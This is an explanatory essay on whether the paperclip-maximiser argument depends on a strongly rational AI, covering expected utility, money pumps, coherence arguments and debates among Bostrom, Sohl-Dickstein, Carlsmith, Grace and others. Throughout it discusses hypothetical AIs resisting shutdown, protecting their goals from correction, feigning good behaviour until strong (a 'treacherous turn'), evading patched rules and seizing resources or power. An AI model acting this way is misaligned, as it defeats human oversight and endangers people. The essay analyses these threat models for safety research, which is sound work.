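# Does the paperclip-maximiser argument need a strongly rational AI, and is a weakly rational AI still an alignment risk?

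## The claim, and what strong and weak rationality mean

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) to show how little a machine's motives need resemble human ones. In his story, well-meaning programmers make a bad mistake in designing the goals of a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and it ends up with paperclips as its top goal. It resists any attempt to change that goal and turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added a version in which the AI has the harmless-sounding goal of making one million paperclips and then stopping.

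Critics object that the paperclip-maximiser argument assumes an agent that pursues a single goal with perfect consistency, and that neither people nor existing AI systems are like that. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "rational" means and on how rational the AI must be for the argument to work.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the two theses that connect an odd goal to a catastrophe in the paperclip-maximiser argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent machine could in principle want almost anything, including paperclips. It concerns which minds are possible and does not predict which ones developers will build. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means, such as resources and survival, serve most final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue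 them whatever else they want.

### Alignment risk and accident

Alignment risk is the risk that an AI does serious harm by acting on ends its developers or users did not intend, rather than by plain error. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to one chapter of Bostrom's book, offers a comparison with satellite navigation. An alignment failure is like a driver typing in the wrong address and getting competent directions to the wrong place. If the unit's wires are crossed, it will more likely give no useful directions at all, which is like an accident.

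*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a system can acquire unintended goals. In goal misspecification, the developers state the goal in a way that allows readings they did not intend. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing but the wrong behaviour after release. Neither description specifies how consistent the resulting agent is, and a rather inconsistent agent could acquire a bad goal in either way.

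There is no sharp line between alignment failure and accident. An AI might pursue an unintended goal for an hour, do damage, and then drop the goal for no reason. Its behaviour would be more goal-directed than a simple malfunction but much less so than a paperclip maximiser's, and much of the disagreement is about how dangerous such cases can be.

### Expected utility and its axioms

The usual formal model of a perfectly consistent agent is the expected utility maximiser. It gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and always picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

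The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how outcomes are given numerical utilities. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Bangkok's utility is the expected utility of the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam that the traveller likes exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

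Suppose an airline offers the traveller either a sure ticket to Bangkok or a prize draw with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. The draw has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and the ticket has 0.75, so an expected utility maximiser always enters the draw. If the chance of Cardiff drops to 70%, it takes the ticket. The scale is arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok becomes 4 and every choice stays the same.

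Why should an agent choose in this way? In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer that starts from preferences alone. They laid down four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between gambles:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or rates them equal.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A.
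- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers B to A still prefers B when each comes as one prize in an otherwise identical lottery.

Their theorem states that an agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The agent need not actually calculate anything. Demski, who works on AI alignment, describes this as "best-average-case decision making". The axioms also don't restrict what the agent wants. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so a saint and a paperclip maximiser can both satisfy the axioms.

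Strong rationality means having complete, consistent and stable preferences and always choosing what best serves them. This requires more than the four axioms do. An agent could satisfy all four on Monday and again on Tuesday with different preferences, and overlook its best available action on both days.

### Five ways of falling short

A weakly rational agent pursues goals competently in many situations but falls short of that standard in some respect. It can do so in at least five quite different ways.

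One is noisy choice, as when the traveller above enters the draw four times and takes the ticket the fifth time, though nothing has changed. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, described something like this when he wrote that misbehaving language models are almost never pursuing a clear rival goal. He observed that they instead do something poorly conceived, and that what they do depends on the random seed or small details of the prompt's wording. Such noise can hide a steady preference without removing it. Over a thousand choices, the traveller still usually picks the option with the higher utility.

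Circular preferences are a more serious failure of rationality. An agent that prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C violates transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a sensible person might form such preferences. A car buyer might focus on speed when comparing one pair of cars, safety when comparing another, and beauty when comparing the third. No utility function can represent these preferences, because each option would need a higher number than itself. The agent is also vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that it finds acceptable individually but that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

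An agent with incomplete preferences cannot rank some pairs of options, and does not regard them as equally good either. It may, for example, be unable to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. It is disputed whether this is a failing. Many philosophers hold that rationality governs the judgments an agent makes and does not require it to compare every pair of options. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask only that the agent could complete its preferences without breaking the other rules. An agent with incomplete preferences may therefore be weakly rational by the definition above without being irrational by either of these standards.

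An agent's goals can also change with context or time. They may be consistent at any one moment but different an hour later or in another setting. In the original paperclip paper, Bostrom described humans roughly this way, as having competing drives that depend on their state, often with no identifiable top goal and perhaps with none. He argued that a superintelligence would keep its goal because changing it would make the present goal less likely to be achieved, but he said this reasoning applies to an agent with a clearly identified top goal and need not apply to humans.

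Finally, limited search can affect an agent whatever its preferences. A chess program has a single, fixed goal of winning, but it cannot examine every line of play, so it sometimes misses the best move. Every physical system has this limit, because any rich environment allows far more possible actions than a computer could check.

These shortcomings differ greatly in how much they should reassure us. A strong chess program has limited search, but knowing this doesn't help a person playing against it. An agent whose goals shift from hour to hour, however, might well abandon a long plan halfway through. Both are "not strongly rational", so we learn very little about either from that description.

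### The argument

The critics' claim can now take the form of an argument:

1. The paperclip scenario, and the most stubborn alignment problems, need a strongly rational agent.
2. Real AI systems are not strongly rational.
3. So the scenario and those problems tell us little about real AI systems.

The problems that are hard to fix are mostly those in which the AI resists correction, either by protecting its goal from change or by behaving well until it is strong enough to stop. Sohl-Dickstein makes nearly this claim. He argues that people who fear misaligned superintelligence assume a very intelligent machine will also be "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent in its behaviour than any human or human institution. A supercoherent AI with a slightly wrong goal could seem cooperative until that goal conflicted with human interests. He thinks an incoherent AI would show its faults at every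 stage of development.

Much of this debate takes place on internet forums, where some writers go further and argue that a single fixed goal is an unnatural form for intelligence, since neither evolution nor machine learning seems to produce one. They think animals and trained networks have many values, which past rewards have strengthened or weakened and which different situations activate.

The way proponents have written supports premise 1. The million-paperclip version in *Superintelligence* explicitly relies on expected utility. The AI never gives exactly zero probability to having miscounted, so counting again always has a higher expected utility than stopping. An agent that ignored very small differences would stop. Formal work on power-seeking also often assumes an expected utility maximiser. Tarsney, who finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, does so throughout.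 He calls this a "substantive assumption", though a standard one in the field, and he doubts the usual defence of it, which is that optimisation will weed out any agent open to sure losses.

Bostrom's own account counts against premise 1. By "intelligence" he means, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and he allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in this sense in every domain. He also warns that a system can fail demanding standards of rationality and still be very powerful. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses a more recent pessimistic argument, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It describes their argument as starting from a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training, rather than from a tidy goal. In their argument, catastrophe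 comes when those drives operate in a much more powerful system or in unfamiliar conditions.

Premise 2 looks safer. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, write that large language models do not appear to be maximisers of any kind, and find it hard to picture one counting and recounting a pile of paperclips while it consumes the world. They caution that newer reasoning models go through a second phase of training that rewards correct answers and relies less on imitating people, which could bring back the alien behaviour that imitation prevented. Whether greater capability makes systems more consistent is a separate dispute.

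But the two premises have to use "strongly rational" in the same sense, and it is easy to switch senses by accident. If limited search makes a system weakly rational, premise 2 is true of every machine anyone will ever build. Premise 1 would then have to be that a paperclip catastrophe requires unlimited search, which is hard to believe, since a machine could take over factories with a plan that works but is not the best possible. The argument is stronger if "weakly rational" means having goals that shift, because an agent has much less reason to protect a goal that does not last. In that sense, though, premise 2 is a factual claim about particular systems, and testing it requires measuring them.

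### Two questions

Two questions are therefore worth keeping apart. Does premise 1 hold? And if it does, does any alignment risk remain?

Whether a weakly rational AI is still an alignment risk is easy to overlook, because the argument's conclusion concerns only the paperclip scenario and similar ones. In a forum discussion of Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one critic took him to be assuming that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently. That assumption is wrong, since a flood can do harm without planning, but Sohl-Dickstein's argument does not depend on it. He accepts that incoherent AI would be dangerous and supports work on alignment, but he compares the danger to industrial accidents or misinformation rather than extinction.

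Others think much more remains. Some writers consider the expected utility maximiser a poor model of real AI but still see AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and hold that the case for worry never depended on that model. They argue that power is useful to goal-directed systems of any sort, and that competition may favour the systems that seek it. Salib and Goldstein argue that competition for scarce resources drives fairly ordinary people into crime and war, and could cause similar conflict between people and human-like AI. Bengio and colleagues think an agent with superhuman abilities would be a serious danger if it had an ordinary human drive for self-preservation or human moral flaws. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to Sohl-Dickstein, proposes judging a system by its influence on its surroundings rather than by its coherence.

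Sohl-Dickstein concedes that the capability an agent brings to a goal may be roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while the coherent fraction falls from 60% to 30%, the agent becomes five times as effective despite being less coherent.

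## The paperclip maximiser, step by step

The five kinds of weak rationality affect the paperclip story differently, and a shortcoming that ruins one step may hardly affect the next. Multiplying capability by coherence misses these differences because it treats coherence as a single quantity. In the story, the AI has one final goal, and no number of paperclips is enough for it. It plans far ahead, gathers resources, resists shutdown and protects its goal from change. Finally, it defeats the people who try to stop it.

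### The seven steps

An agent whose only final goal is paperclips ranks outcomes by how many paperclips they contain. Its preferences cannot be circular or incomplete, because numbers always have an order. This step of the argument therefore fails if the AI's preferences are circular or incomplete, or if its goals shift. The step still holds if the AI's choices are noisy or its search is limited, since an agent can want only paperclips and be bad at getting them. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like this than one with human-like values. Some philosophers doubt that, because programmers would still have to specify what counts as a paperclip.

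Whether a goal has a limit depends on the goal itself, so a strongly rational agent could want exactly ten paperclips and a very muddled one could want endlessly more of something. None of the five shortcomings directly breaks this step, although several matter a great deal when a strict maximiser has a limited goal.

Long-range planning also depends partly on the goal. An agent that cares only about the next hour has no use for a ten-year plan, however rational it is. *Superintelligence 12* notes that long-term investment in infrastructure is less valuable to an agent with a short time horizon or a goal that takes few resources to meet. Of the shortcomings, shifting goals do the most harm to a long plan, and circular preferences could send an agent back and forth between the plan's stages. The effect of noise depends on whether the agent can recover from mistakes. If a plan has a thousand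 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the plan without a slip about once in 23,000 attempts. If it can notice a slip and try again, the same noise only slows it down. Incomplete preferences and limited search need not stop an agent either, since it can pick one of two options that it can't rank and follow a plan that isn't the best available.

Gathering resources is much harder to disrupt. Bostrom argues that advanced technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, so they are useful whatever the goal. They also become easier to get, because an AI that can build a self-copying spacecraft can gradually spread through much of the universe after a single successful launch. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the extra material for computers and defences.

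None of this requires precise calculation. An agent with noisy choices will still usually take an option that is much better than the alternative. An agent with limited search can still think of getting more steel, and one that cannot rank paperclips against staples can see that steel is useful for both. An agent whose goal shifts from paperclips to staples still has the steel it gathered. Circular preferences are more of a handicap, but only if a rival knows about them and could use a series of trades to take what the agent has gathered.

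The AI in this argument wants steel because paperclips are made of it, not because it craves dominance. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, objects that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, which would be a good reply to someone who thought AI would crave dominance. Bostrom allows that some agents may not expand. An agent without technology that makes expansion easy may find it not worth the effort, and one whose rivals have already claimed everything may have nowhere to expand.

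An AI has a reason to resist shutdown, even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it can do more for its goal if it is still running. For software, the survival of the goal matters more than the survival of a particular machine, since a copy elsewhere with the same goal would do just as well. Shifting goals weaken this reason, because the AI may soon be working for something else. Incomplete preferences can remove it if the AI doesn't rank shutdown against continuing to run, and some proposals for safer AI rely on this. Circular preferences interfere only if shutdown is one of the options in the circle. Limited search hardly matters, because staying switched on is an easy strategy to find.

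Noise matters here if people can keep trying to intervene. An AI that fails to resist one attempt in a hundred, on average, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a hundred attempts. Noise matters much less if escaping once puts the AI out of reach.

This step fails almost by definition for an AI whose goals keep shifting, because it has no stable goal to protect. An AI with circular preferences has no clear ranking to defend, and one with incomplete preferences may have no preference between its present goal and a new one. An AI with noisy choices or limited search still has a reason to protect its goal. But even a strongly rational agent may have reason to change its goal. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent adopts honouring its commitments as a final goal so that others will trust it and make deals with it. In another, it discards part of its goal because that part isn't worth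 the resources needed to store it. People do something similar when they decide to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

Goal protection could also hold an AI back from improving itself. Salib and Goldstein report Salib's 2024 argument that a rational AI might not want to create a more powerful version of itself, because it could not be sure that the new version would share its goals. A less careful AI might go ahead anyway, so weak rationality could make self-improvement more likely.

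Prevailing over human opposition depends mostly on capability. The AI has to be better than its opponents, not perfect, so limited search blocks this step only if the AI searches worse than they do. Circular and incomplete preferences matter mainly through their effects on the earlier steps. How much noise and shifting goals matter depends on how the AI tries to prevail. *Superintelligence* describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once they can no longer stop it. This requires considerable consistency, since a single hostile act caused by noise could give the AI away, and a change of goal could remove its reason for waiting. An AI that was already strong enough to win openly would need much less consistency.

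### Counting to a million

The endless recounting in the million-paperclip version of the story is easier to assess with some numbers. Suppose the AI assigns a utility of 1 to there being exactly one million paperclips and 0 to anything else. Its expected utility is then just the probability that it has succeeded. It finishes the job and is 0.999999 confident in the count, which leaves one chance in a million of a mistake. One more check would catch a mistake, if there is one, with a probability of one in a thousand, and the AI would then correct it. The check therefore adds a billionth to the probability of success:

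- Stop now: 0.999999
- Check once more, then stop: 0.999999001

If checking has no downside, a strict maximiser checks. When it finds nothing wrong, its remaining doubt shrinks by about a thousandth of its size, so the next check is worth slightly less than a billionth. After 1,000 checks the doubt is about 37% of what it was, and after 10,000 it is less than a twenty-thousandth. The doubt never reaches zero, so the AI keeps checking for ever, and it has a reason to gather more resources if they would improve its checks. An agent that needs a confidence of only 0.999 is already above that, so it stops at once.

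The argument for endless checking assumes that checking uses up nothing the AI values. Bostrom says that an agent that has to make 32 paperclips would go on testing as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. Suppose instead that each check lowers utility by half a billionth on the same scale. The strict maximiser then stops after 693 checks, because the next one would lower utility by more than it was expected to add. An AI that cares only about the count has nothing to weigh against further checking, whereas one that also cared a little about electricity would have a reason to stop. Endless recounting therefore requires an AI that strictly maximises and has no competing concern.

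A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggested building in such limits, for example by capping the energy the AI may use or letting it settle for 89% to 95% confidence. The commenter also noted that Bostrom considers very similar suggestions and concludes that constraining the AI would still be extremely difficult.

Most forms of weak rationality would also end the recounting. An agent that chooses noisily could not respond reliably to a difference of a billionth. If it chose between checking and switching itself off roughly by coin toss, its chance of making twenty checks in a row would be about one in a million. An agent with limited ability to calculate might round the two options to the same number, and one with shifting goals would eventually turn to something else.

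Gathering resources usually makes a far larger difference. If access to a steelworks raises the AI's chance of filling its order from 10% to 90%, the gain is 800 million times the value of that first recount, and even a very sloppy agent would act on it. The recounting version therefore depends on strong rationality far more than resource-gathering does. Critics are right to doubt that real systems would keep recounting, but that doubt does not apply to an AI that takes a steelworks it was never meant to have. An agent's willingness to stop at 0.999 also does not restrict how it gets there, which is a problem for designs based on satisficers, agents that accept any option above a set standard.

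### Why patches fail

A rule against one harmful plan may lead an AI with a dangerous goal to choose another. Suppose programmers ask an AI to make people smile, and its best plan is to paralyse their facial muscles. If the programmers forbid that, it may alter people's brain chemistry instead. It can know what the programmers meant, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they meant. Here, an alignment problem is robust if it returns after each attempt to fix it.

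A strict optimiser has this problem because it in effect ranks every plan it can find by how well it serves its goal. If the 10,000 best plans are all harmful, forbidding the first leaves 9,999 that still rank above the best harmless one. The next plan is also likely to resemble the one just forbidden. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "nearest unblocked neighbor". In his example, developers make an AI unwilling to lie, and it finds a way to take over the world without lying. He adds that the argument applies even to an AI that conforms perfectly to human moral rules, if it has enough routes to power.

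One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* thought one general rule would be enough: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter argued that an AI that couldn't understand this rule would be no more likely to understand "make ten paperclips". This is a fair point about understanding, and today's language models make it look stronger than it did in 2014. But it doesn't show whether the AI would be motivated by the whole instruction or only by the part about paperclips.

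A patch could work on a system made of context-dependent habits, because such a system may not look for a way round each rule. It has no master ranking of plans. It tends to do what earned reward in similar situations, so discouraging one habit does not automatically bring forward the next most effective route to the same end. Similarly, a person who wants to get rich but won't commit murder does not usually look for ways to cause deaths that fall just outside the definition.

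But training may also reward the habit of trying another way whenever the first is blocked, since difficult tasks often require it. A system with that habit could get round a rule in situations that trigger the habit, even without an overall goal. Its habit of obeying the rule might also fail in a situation unlike any in training. So we shouldn't expect a weakly rational AI to search for loopholes with the persistence that makes a strict optimiser so hard to correct, but some of the rules we add to correct it may still fail.

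### Would the decisive system be more coherent?

Some of the forum writers who consider a single fixed goal unnatural also argue that alignment research needs rethinking. They believe the field's standard fears, such as an AI hiding its goal during training to keep that goal from being changed, assume a far more coherent system than training is likely to produce. Several commenters replied that today's systems are not the ones to worry about. They expect the system that decides humanity's future to be strongly coherent, even if earlier systems are not.

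One commenter compared aligning AI to a rocket launch that nobody can repeat. Engineers have to work out how to steer the rocket before it reaches space, and the commenter argued that by the time people can observe a strongly coherent AI, it will be too late to align it. The commenter allowed that less coherent AI might gradually push people aside over 20 to 40 years, but expected somebody to find the trick needed to build a coherent maximiser about five years into that process. The maximiser would then kill everyone long before the slower process finished.

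One suggestion was that such a system might come about if an AI able to modify itself turned its jumble of habits into something like a utility function, to get more of what it wanted. The sceptic who had started the discussion asked whether the others would take a pill that turned them into expected utility maximisers. The sceptic would refuse it, and thought that an agent with changeable values would refuse too, because the change would go against values it already had. People still disagree about how strong the pressure towards consistency is.

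Another commenter's answer does not depend on it. An agent that would never turn itself into a maximiser might still build one, perhaps by putting a capable mind inside a loop that scores its plans against a fixed goal. The sceptic objected that people don't know how to design a capable maximiser, and can only train systems and see what they get. The commenter thought people might well learn how within a few years, or AI systems might learn it for them.

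These replies leave much of the critics' argument intact. If catastrophe requires a strongly coherent system, then premise 1 of that argument is true, and the dispute is about how long premise 2 will remain true. But weakly rational systems would still matter, because they may build the strongly coherent one. One participant argued for this reason that any useful alignment work people can do will be on weakly coherent AI.

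### A tangle of strange drives

Yudkowsky and Soares reject premise 1. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page on their book's website, outlines their case (Sable is an AI in the book's fictional scenario). They argue that as AIs become more intelligent, they take more initiative and pursue their own ends. The AIs' preferences will be strange and at least slightly different from what anyone intended, and those small differences will be enough for them to prefer a world without people.

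*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the site, uses flattery as an example of such a drive. Developers might have wanted a model that praised people when it would help them. But training often rewarded flattering the user, and seems to have produced something more like a basic impulse to flatter. A system with thousands of such impulses would look nothing like a paperclip maximiser.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the AI having many preferences. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes from the book's fifth chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one preference in a huge, complicated mix is likely to be open-ended. They say this makes the whole mix open-ended, since the AI can always do slightly better by using a little more matter and energy. If an AI has 100 independent preferences, each with a 5% chance of being open-ended, there is a 99.4% chance that at least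 one is.

This argument requires much less than strong rationality. The AI can make noisy choices and have conflicting drives, as long as the open-ended drive keeps influencing its behaviour when the others are satisfied. An AI could fail to meet this condition if only certain situations trigger the drive, because the drive might then be inactive most of the time and never support a long plan.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks it plausible that AIs built with present methods will have strange motivations, and he grants that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a world of almost no value to humans. But he questions whether an AI would have so many drives, since its goal might instead be a single, odd version of "reward". He also points out that an AI can have some reason to take over, but not enough to try.

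Carlsmith distinguishes several motives that affect whether an AI would attempt a takeover. Ambition is how much the AI wants the power a takeover would bring, and inhibition is how averse it is to the means. It may also fear the results of a failed attempt, or be fairly content with what it can get by behaving well. One open-ended drive gives the AI some ambition, but the other motives could still outweigh it. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are generally assuming that takeover would have essentially no downside for the AI, in which case even a slight ambition would be enough.

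The inhibitions Carlsmith has in mind apply to actions, not to their long-term results. An AI with a rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if refusing will cause it to tell five lies later. An AI trying to minimise its total number of lies would tell one now to prevent the five. If we describe the rule-following AI as a maximiser, its utility function has to change from moment to moment to give special weight to the lie it could tell now. It is therefore weakly rational by the standard of stable preferences, and in Carlsmith's account this is part of what makes it safe.

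Carlsmith also thinks that rules of this kind can work even if the AI's concepts are somewhat strange. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that leads to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in certain other cases. The AI may still act honestly in the unusual situations it actually meets. Similarly, image classifiers correctly label most new photographs of cats, even though specially altered pictures that would not mislead a person can fool them. Producing the most cat-like image possible would be a harder test of whether a system had the right concept of a cat, and Carlsmith thinks maximising a long-term goal is more like that test.

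The comparison has limits, because a classifier can mislabel an occasional cat without much harm, whereas an AI may need to attempt a takeover only once. Carlsmith agrees that an AI would have to be far more reliable than a classifier. He expects Yudkowsky and Soares to say that good behaviour in today's unfamiliar situations differs in important ways from the kind that matters most. He also concedes that strange concepts make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and that his argument gives no extra reason to worry less about AIs that fake good behaviour in training.

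It also doesn't remove the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. People will want some AIs to pursue results over years, such as making money, and rules against breaking the law or resisting shutdown will get in the way. If a rule has too little weight, the AI will break it when the stakes are high enough, but if it has too much, the AI may become too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith is mainly optimistic about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes could help with safety research. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power.

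A central disagreement is therefore about how many routes to takeover the AI would have. If there are many and it would lose almost nothing by trying them, a single open-ended drive may be enough to lead to a takeover, however disorganised the AI's other motives are. If people can block most of the routes and make the rest risky, the AI's inhibitions have far fewer cases to cover, and an AI with a disorganised mix of strange drives might be safe enough to work with for a while.

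## The trader with circular preferences: do capable systems become strongly rational?

A disorganised mix of drives might become more consistent over time. An old argument in AI safety holds that inconsistent preferences make an agent lose things it wants, so a capable agent will get rid of them. If that is right, the critics' second premise, that real AI systems are not strongly rational, will become less true as the systems improve.

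The usual illustration is a money pump. In the version in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and would rather have any fruit than none. Suppose that it will pay one cent for any swap it likes, and that it starts with an apple:

- It pays a cent to swap the apple for a quince.
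- It pays a cent to swap the quince for a pear.
- It pays a cent to swap the pear for an apple.

The agent has its apple back and is three cents poorer. After a thousand rounds, it still has one apple but has lost $30 it could have spent on fruit, even though it wanted every one of the 3,000 swaps.

### From a leak to a utility function

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made this argument part of a forecast. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he assumed that intelligent systems will find ways to improve themselves, and argued that one way they would do so is by becoming more rational. In a talk on the same subject, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he counts a system as exploited if it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. He says an agent can avoid this only by behaving as though it were maximising expected utility, with probabilities that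 it updates correctly on new evidence. An AI that could inspect its own design would therefore find and fix flaws like the fruit trader's circular preferences. It would end up with a utility function, which it would then protect from change.

Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He used pizza toppings instead of fruit and extended the argument to choices between gambles. He holds that if an agent's choices fit no utility function, the agent must somewhere be giving up things it wants and getting nothing in return. He also thinks it is significant that so many separate mathematical results lead to expected utility, while no rival theory has comparable support.

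A related argument is that a superintelligent AI would look to us like an expected utility maximiser, even if some of its inconsistencies remained. It would be better than we are at finding them, so it would already have dealt with any that we could spot and exploit.

These arguments show that circular preferences can lead to losses, but an agent may not change its preferences as a result. *AI prediction case study 5*, a review of Omohundro's paper, notes that a theorem about which agents can be exploited does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser. Omohundro accepts that real agents can be only approximately rational. AI Impacts lists what an agent like the fruit trader would need to correct its preferences without outside help. It would have to notice the circle, which could be hard if it can't easily inspect its own preferences. The likely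 loss would have to be large enough to deserve attention, and the trader would have to see that loss as a reason to change its preferences and be able to change them.

The trader spent three cents on three swaps, each of which it thought worth a cent. It could conclude that its preferences are at fault, or that three cents was a fair price for three improvements. One forum writer imagined an agent that values an apple at both $1 and $2. The agent will trade $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, so by its own reckoning almost any amount of money is as good as any other. It then seems to have as much reason to become less consistent as to become more consistent. The writer had the impression that people do become more consistent over time, and she asked what practical considerations lead them to do so.

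### The robot that twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to the inference that a system is dangerous because it maximises expected utility. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) sets out his argument before replying to it. Shah points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, suppose a robot just twitches on the floor, and a utility function gives 1 point to each action the robot would in fact take after that exact history and 0 to any other action. Over 100 moves the robot scores 100, and a robot that ever did anything else would score at most 99. The twitching robot is a perfect expected utility maximiser, but it gathers no steel and doesn't resist being switched off.

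The same defence is available for the fruit trader, who may like swapping fruit. Grace compares the trader to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. The traveller ends up where they started with less money, but they wanted the trip.

Shah also imagines a world without chance, in which an AI can predict everything. Most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern gambles, so in that world their theorem requires little more than transitivity. If AI is dangerous in our world, it would presumably be dangerous in that one too. But we can't infer that an AI will take over just because it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. Shah doesn't conclude from this that AI is safe. He thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but his reasons concern people and training methods, not the theorem.

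One reply is that training will weed out such odd utility functions. If developers reward an AI for its results, going through a cycle of swaps earns less than achieving something, so a preference for particular sequences of twitches or swaps will not survive. Natural selection has done much the same to animals, which mostly behave as if they rank the things they want. A commenter who sides with Shah accepted this, but pointed out that the argument now needs the extra premise that the AI cares about outcomes. That premise has good support because developers do reward outcomes, but the support comes from facts about training rather than from the money-pump argument.

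Grace herself replies that the argument about twitching is about what is logically possible, but the probability of different behaviour is what matters. She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it really has, not on whether an observer can invent preferences that fit what it does. In her example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 version that adds morning classes, then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one.

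Suppose the program wants its user to have both a good membership and money, but weighs the two differently in each comparison. It is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a more consistent competitor might replace it. The dollar would not be wasted if the program liked that exact sequence of purchases, and an observer could always interpret its behaviour that way.

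Grace thinks that an agent reformed in this way would usually become more goal-directed. An agent that will trade anything from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on a fixed rate, such as 12, and waste less. It is unlikely to start caring about one particular sequence of trades. Similarly, a company that rotates through three chief executives with different plans will get less done than one that sticks with a single chief executive.

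The weak point in her reply is the appeal to real preferences. One critic objected that she gives no account of them that doesn't rely on behaviour, and if behaviour defines them, Shah's construction applies again. Grace admits she isn't sure what should count as a preference, but she thinks the distinction is real. She imagines two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other are arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but we expect the second to drive off eventually.

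She also concedes that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and she gives the Allais paradox as an example. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases the choice is whether to give up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, because the other 89% is the same either way. Choosing differently in the two cases violates the independence axiom.

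An agent that tries to make its preferences consistent can also fail. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges and pears inconsistently and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas. Grace guesses that such failures are less common than real improvements, but says she doesn't know.

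### The egg and the album

Another objection is that the theorem behind the argument doesn't exist. One critic checked the results that AI safety writers usually cite and found none stating that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be open to a sure loss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four axioms with expected utility and isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments show how a bookmaker could profit from someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are sometimes worse than an alternative and never better, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

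Completeness is the assumption that matters most here. Suppose an agent could have a Fabergé egg (A), the egg and a dollar (A+), or its long-lost wedding album (B). It prefers A+ to A, but it can't rank the album against either. This is different from liking the egg and the album equally. Someone who is indifferent between two ten-dollar payments will take whichever comes with an extra dollar, but adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make this agent prefer it to the album.

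The agent starts with A+. Someone offers it the album in exchange, and since it doesn't prefer A+ to the album, it may accept. Then someone offers it the plain egg, A, for the album, and it may accept again. It now has A, when it could have kept A+. If it tossed a fair coin over each offer, this would happen a quarter of the time.

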